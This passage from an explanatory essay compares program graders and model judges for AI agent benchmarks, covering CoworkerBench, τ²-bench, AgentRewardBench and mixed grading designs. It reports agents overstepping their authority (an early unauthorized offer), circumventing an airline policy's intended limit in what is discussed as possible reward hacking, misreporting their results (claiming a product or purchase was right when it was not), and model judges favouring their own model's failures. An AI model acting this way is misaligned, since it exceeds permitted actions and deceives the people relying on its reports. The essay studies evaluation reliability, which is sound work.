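In the $40 task, a program can easily check that the customer has one new charge, but not whether the agent explained the charge clearly and politely or had the authority to make a promise in its message. Srivastava's construction-finance benchmark can test one kind of authority with a program because making a payment without approval requires a particular tool call, whereas a promise can take any wording.

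Barres and colleagues describe such a promise in a *CoworkerBench* task. The agent plays a programming director at a television station, and a network broadcast has displaced a show that an advertiser paid for. The agent may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. In two of three runs, GPT-6.2 Astra made the offer too early. All the schedules could still be correct when the day ended, and a later email withdrawing the offer wouldn't undo it.

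It is just as hard to check whether an agent kept a secret. On *CoworkerBench*'s checks of discretion and fairness, agents most often failed by revealing a secret while refusing to share it, for example by hedging in a way that made the answer obvious. A program that searched the agent's messages for the text of the secret would miss such leaks.

### The airline workaround

Programs can also reject a solution that nobody foresaw. The best-known example comes from the airline tasks in τ²-bench. A customer needs to change a basic economy booking, but under the policy agents can't modify the flights on such bookings, so the expected response is a refusal. The same policy allows any passenger to change cabin, and allows passengers in higher cabins to change flights. Claude Opus 4.5 used these rules to upgrade the customer first and then change the flights, and the grader failed the run.

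Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that finding a way around an intended limit could count as reward hacking (gaming the rules of a test) in other contexts. Anthropic is more cautious in the model's system card, which describes the upgrade as a permitted route to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. The card also describes a second workaround, in which the model canceled the booking and rebooked on the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this wasn't a "modification".

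So this may not have been a false fail. The customer would probably call the run a success, but the airline might not, if it sells basic economy cheaply because those passengers can't change their plans. A person or a model judge would have to choose between the policy's wording and its purpose, and the text supports either.

The better remedy is to rewrite the policy. When Anthropic stated that the airline wanted to prevent modifications by any route, the model stopped using the workarounds. Anthropic also advised against using the airline section to compare models, because an agent that reads the policy closely can score lower than one that simply refuses.

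### Three verdicts on the same web tasks

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), four models attempted 351 web-browsing tasks, such as shopping and updating IT records, from five benchmarks. A team of six experts decided whether each of the 1,302 runs had succeeded. The researchers compared these decisions with those of the benchmarks' own rule-based graders and 12 model judges.

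Precision is the share of passed runs that succeeded, so false passes lower it. Recall is the share of successful runs that the grader passed, so false fails lower it. The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

For every 100 successful runs, the rules accepted 56, along with 11 failed runs. The GPT-4o judge accepted 83, along with 36 failed runs.

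One false fail came from a question about the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the name by itself. The judges' false passes often came from relying on the agent's own account. In one run, the agent opened the second product in the first row of a page instead of the second row and wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. In another false pass, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, but the agent only put it in the cart.

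Model judges were especially poor at identifying harmful side effects. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported that an agent had taken an unnecessary action with possible side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. If the tester can read the records, a state diff finds such changes more reliably.

The choice of grader also changed the ranking. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

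| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic graders scored GPT-4o slightly lower. Judging by the percentages, each agent had only 78 runs, so the automatic graders' gaps amount to two or three runs.

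*An Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the success rates reported by a later judge, WebJudge, differed from the experts' by 5.9 percentage points on average, compared with 9.8 for the rules on the same runs. This measure can make a grader look more accurate than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a grader that wrongly passes ten runs and wrongly fails ten others still reports the right success rate.

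All these judges are now old, and WebArena's rules check text and web pages more than complete records. Programs do much better when they can read an application's state directly. For *OpenComputer* (2026), people graded runs of 120 tasks on desktop software. A program that inspected the software afterward matched their verdict on 113 tasks, and a model judge that studied screenshots matched it on 95. Both used the same checklists, and the gap between them was smaller on individual items (the program agreed with people on 97.3% and the model on 92.2%), but one wrong item can change a task's verdict.

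A judge that reads only the transcript may also miss an error that looks normal. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested the effect of one wrong argument in the correct format, which in the $40 task might be another customer's number. A program that had the correct results showed that the wrong argument raised the error rate by 22.0 points, and by 44.7 points when the faulty call ran without an error message. Model judges detected only a fraction of that effect.

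### When a model infers the records

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) presents Proxy State-Based Evaluation, a method meant to keep the advantages of checking final state without building a simulated service. It uses language models for nearly everything.

1. A written scenario gives the customer's goal, the starting records, the required final records and the behavior expected of the agent.
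2. One model plays the customer, and others play the tools.
3. After each tool call, a model called the state tracker reads the whole history and writes down what the records should now contain.
4. At the end, a judge compares the inferred records and the agent's messages with the scenario.

A company can therefore test an agent before its tools exist. But there is no database to check the tracker against. In the $40 task, the ticket service accepted a note and later dropped it. Under this method, that could happen only if the scenario included it or one of the models invented it.

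Chuang and colleagues report that people and the judge agreed more than 90% of the time, but two experts and the judge all agreed in only 82.7% of cases on whether the agent had achieved the goal. They all agreed in 94.7% of cases on whether the simulated tools had invented information, and in the same share on whether the simulated customer had. The three figures average 90.7%, which may be where the reported 90% comes from. By the judge's count, inventions occurred in only about 1% of runs, so a judge that always answered "no" to both questions about invention would also agree with people most of the time.

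The 82.7% agreement on goals may understate how often the judge agreed with each expert, because disagreement between the experts also lowers it. The sample was reportedly 50 conversations, but no whole number out of 50 gives 82.7%, so the percentage may be based on something other than conversations. In a separate test, human reviewers found 92% of 50 inferred changes to the records correct.

The scores also depended on the judge. When Chuang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the runs while GPT-5 ran the simulation, all five agents they compared scored 5 to 12 points lower than in the main experiment. The ranking stayed the same, and the Gemini agent did not benefit. The method therefore looks better suited to comparing versions of an agent under one fixed judge than to estimating how often an agent would succeed with real customers.

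### Written checks for a model judge

*CoworkerBench* gives its judge much more precise instructions. Its 100 tasks have 566 written checks, each stating one thing the agent must or must not do. A check also lists the facts it requires, the reason it matters, and examples of what to accept and reject. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reads the records and messages from the run and rules on each check separately, with quotations as evidence. The run passes only if every check passes.

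A program then searches for each quotation. If it can't find one, this counts against the judge's record but never changes the verdict. The program can detect invented evidence, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from a real quotation. The judge may also answer that it can't decide, and then the run gets no score.

Before using the checks, Barres and colleagues tested them on a correct run for each task and 690 deliberately wrong runs. The correct runs passed every check, and each wrong run failed the checks it was supposed to fail.

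Ten human reviewers then graded some of the same runs without seeing the judge's rulings. A reviewer agreed with the judge on 93.1% of rulings and with a second reviewer on 90.4%. Agreement this high is partly automatic, because most checks pass. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, compares the observed agreement *p_o* with the agreement *p_e* that two graders would reach by chance, given how often each passes a check:

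*κ* = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.71 between a reviewer and the judge, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement. The judge had passed 29.5% of the checks that a reviewer marked as failed.

The judge graded each of 1,057 runs three times and gave the same verdict every time on 98.1% of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different company, agreed with it on 178 of 180 verdicts when given the same checks. Yet after pairs of reviewers had discussed their answers, they failed 8 of the 73 runs that the judge had passed (11%) and passed none that it had failed. The reviewers had seen the judge's rulings by then, which would tend to increase agreement, so the true error rate could be higher.

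If the same 11% applied to the benchmark's best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, its single-run pass rate would fall from 68.2% to about 61%. Barres and colleagues don't make this correction, because the reviewed runs came from two other models and mostly used earlier versions of the tasks.

The results suggest that a grader with only technical checks would miss many failures. On average, the eleven models passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent can pass alone with what it has been given. They passed 69.7% of the organizational checks, which depend on other people's roles, decisions or interests, and 61.3% of the organizational checks that concern discretion and fairness. The three strongest configurations failed 305 runs on tasks with both kinds of check, and 79% of those runs passed every technical check. More reasoning cut failures to do something required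 by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%.

### The same runs without the checks

To find out how much the written checks contributed, Barres and colleagues gave five strong models 446 of the runs without the checks. Each model read every transcript three times and answered a single question, whether the agent had handled the workday well. The table compares their answers with the verdicts of the judge that had the checks.

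| Model | Approved runs that had passed | Rejected runs that had failed | Change in rejections for its own model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70% | 69% | −33 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 38% | −4 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95% | 30% | −25 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 30% | −24 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97% | 22% | +7 points |

Four of the five judges missed more than half of the failed runs. Astra caught more, but it also rejected 30% of the runs that had passed.

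When a model approved a run despite a failed check that reviewers had rated as fair, its explanation identified the mistake and excused it in only 14% of cases. In 47% the explanation didn't mention the problem, and in 39% it described the action as right. Most of these approvals therefore don't seem to come from the question being looser than the checks, even though an employee can handle a day well and still make one mistake. The models approved the two failed television runs in all 30 readings, and in 19 they endorsed the early offer.

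So the model judges often applied a different standard from the one people had written, and reading the transcript more carefully wouldn't fix that. Without a written standard, a judge may miss the same errors the agent missed.

The last column of the table shows that three models were much more lenient toward their own failures. The changes for Opus and Fable could be due to chance. With the written checks, Barres and colleagues found no measurable leniency by DeepSeek toward its own agent when they compared its verdicts with Astra's. That comparison covered only 60 runs by two agents, but it suggests that asking judges specific questions reduces favoritism.

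Other research supports giving the judge a written standard. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges given a list of subgoals agreed with a human rater at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. However, the paper counted ambiguous cases as agreement, so the true figures are probably lower.

### Professionals in the agent's place

A written standard can be unfair, and *CoworkerBench* is unusual in testing this by having people do the work. Fifty-four business and finance professionals completed 254 simulated workdays on 36 of the tasks. They had the same mail, chat, files and simulated coworkers as the agents. Each earned $100 per workday and up to $50 more for meeting the checks.

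The participants found the tasks hard. In the part of the study that compared working with and without an AI assistant, people working alone met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of their workdays. The assistant raised the share of checks met by about 20 points. The average agent scored 26 points higher than the participants on technical checks and 21 points higher on organizational checks other than discretion. It scored only one point higher on discretion and fairness, a difference that could be due to chance.

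These figures don't show that agents are better employees, because the participants were new to each company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time, while reading took the agents no extra simulated time.

The participants' opinions of the checks are more useful. They explained why they had missed 286 checks, and said they would or probably would have met 204 of those in their own jobs. This suggests that most of the standard matches ordinary professional practice, though people may overestimate how well they would do at work. Participants also said they had met 79 checks that the judge marked as failed. The research team read the logs and found the judge right on 43, partly right on 30 and wrong on 2. The other 4 checks were unfair to someone who had followed the instructions.

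### The costs of people and model judges

Human grading is a slow and imperfect reference. Experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' audit needed 11 minutes per run. At that rate, grading the 10,140 Thinkingbox runs of a single model would take more than 1,800 hours.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Two *CoworkerBench* reviewers who graded independently reached the same verdict on only 73.9% of whole runs, because a run fails if a reviewer rejects even one check. They disagreed most about whether an agent had kept a secret, which was also among the hardest checks for agents. Two reviewers agreed on 78.8% of those checks and 91.3% of the others. A low score for keeping secrets is therefore less certain than a low score for getting a number right.

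A model judge is faster than a person but can still be slow. Grading a *CoworkerBench* run took a median of 14 minutes, almost as long as the agent took to do the work. Pysklo and colleagues also warned that model judges can favor style over correctness.

Changing the judge can make old and new scores hard to compare. When Anthropic ran WebArena for Claude Opus 4.5, it replaced GPT-4, which normally grades some of the text answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the instructions. A newer judge may be more accurate, but part of any difference from earlier scores could come from the change of judge. Barres and colleagues chose a judge with downloadable weights, so other researchers can keep using the same version after its developer replaces it.

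### Combining the graders

The simplest mixed design gives each grader the questions it answers best. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A program checks that the ticket is resolved and that a refund of no more than $100 went through. A model judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the actual policy. Thinkingbox divides grading similarly on the few tasks that need a judge.

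This design removes false passes where the records are correct but the message isn't. If the agent in the $40 task makes the charge, saves the link and then promises the customer an unauthorized discount, a program that reads only the records would pass the run, but a judge asked about promises should fail it. It also removes false fails like the one over Acadia National Park, because the judge can recognize a correct answer in any wording.

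A stricter version lets the judge overturn a pass but never grant one. Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, works this way. Programs first check that each required change is in the records, and a single missing change fails the task, however fluent the agent's report. If every change is there, a judge then considers matters such as policy and the quality of the explanation. Tool-Veritas agreed with experts on 95.5% of verdicts, compared with 81.5% for the four benchmarks in the audit. This comparison isn't fair, though, because the tasks were different and the same team built Tool-Veritas.

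The one-way rule can't correct a false fail. If the agent attaches the receipt link to the ticket instead of writing it in the note, for example, the run fails and the judge can't overturn the result. Letting the judge overturn failures would fix this case, but would bring back the false passes that occur when a judge accepts the agent's claims as true.

*AgentRewardBench*'s figures give a rough idea of these tradeoffs. The table combines the benchmark's rules with the GPT-4o judge. The last two columns are counts per 100 runs that really succeeded. The combined results are ranges because the published figures don't show how often both graders misjudged the same run.

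| Design | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 56 | 11 |
| Judge alone | 83 | 36 |
| Pass only if both accept | 39 to 56 | 0 to 11 |
| Pass if either accepts | 83 to 100 | 36 to 47 |
| People decide when the two disagree | 83 to 100 | 0 to 11 |

Requiring both graders to accept a run can remove false passes, but it can only add to the false fails, which were already the rules' main problem. Requiring both would make more sense with a program that rarely rejects correct work. Accepting a run when either grader accepts it can remove false fails but may add false passes.

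Sending disagreements to people gives the best result in the table, assuming they always decide correctly. It also takes the most human effort, because people would have to read between 52 and 108 runs for every 100 successful runs. A better program and judge would reduce that number.

People who read only the disputed runs will miss the errors that both graders make. For example, if the agent charged the customer twice, a program that didn't count charges and a judge that relied on the agent's report would both pass the run. A tester should therefore also give people a random sample of the runs on which the graders agree. When a person finds a mistake there, it is usually best to correct the program or the written check and regrade every run, because the same mistake has probably affected other runs.
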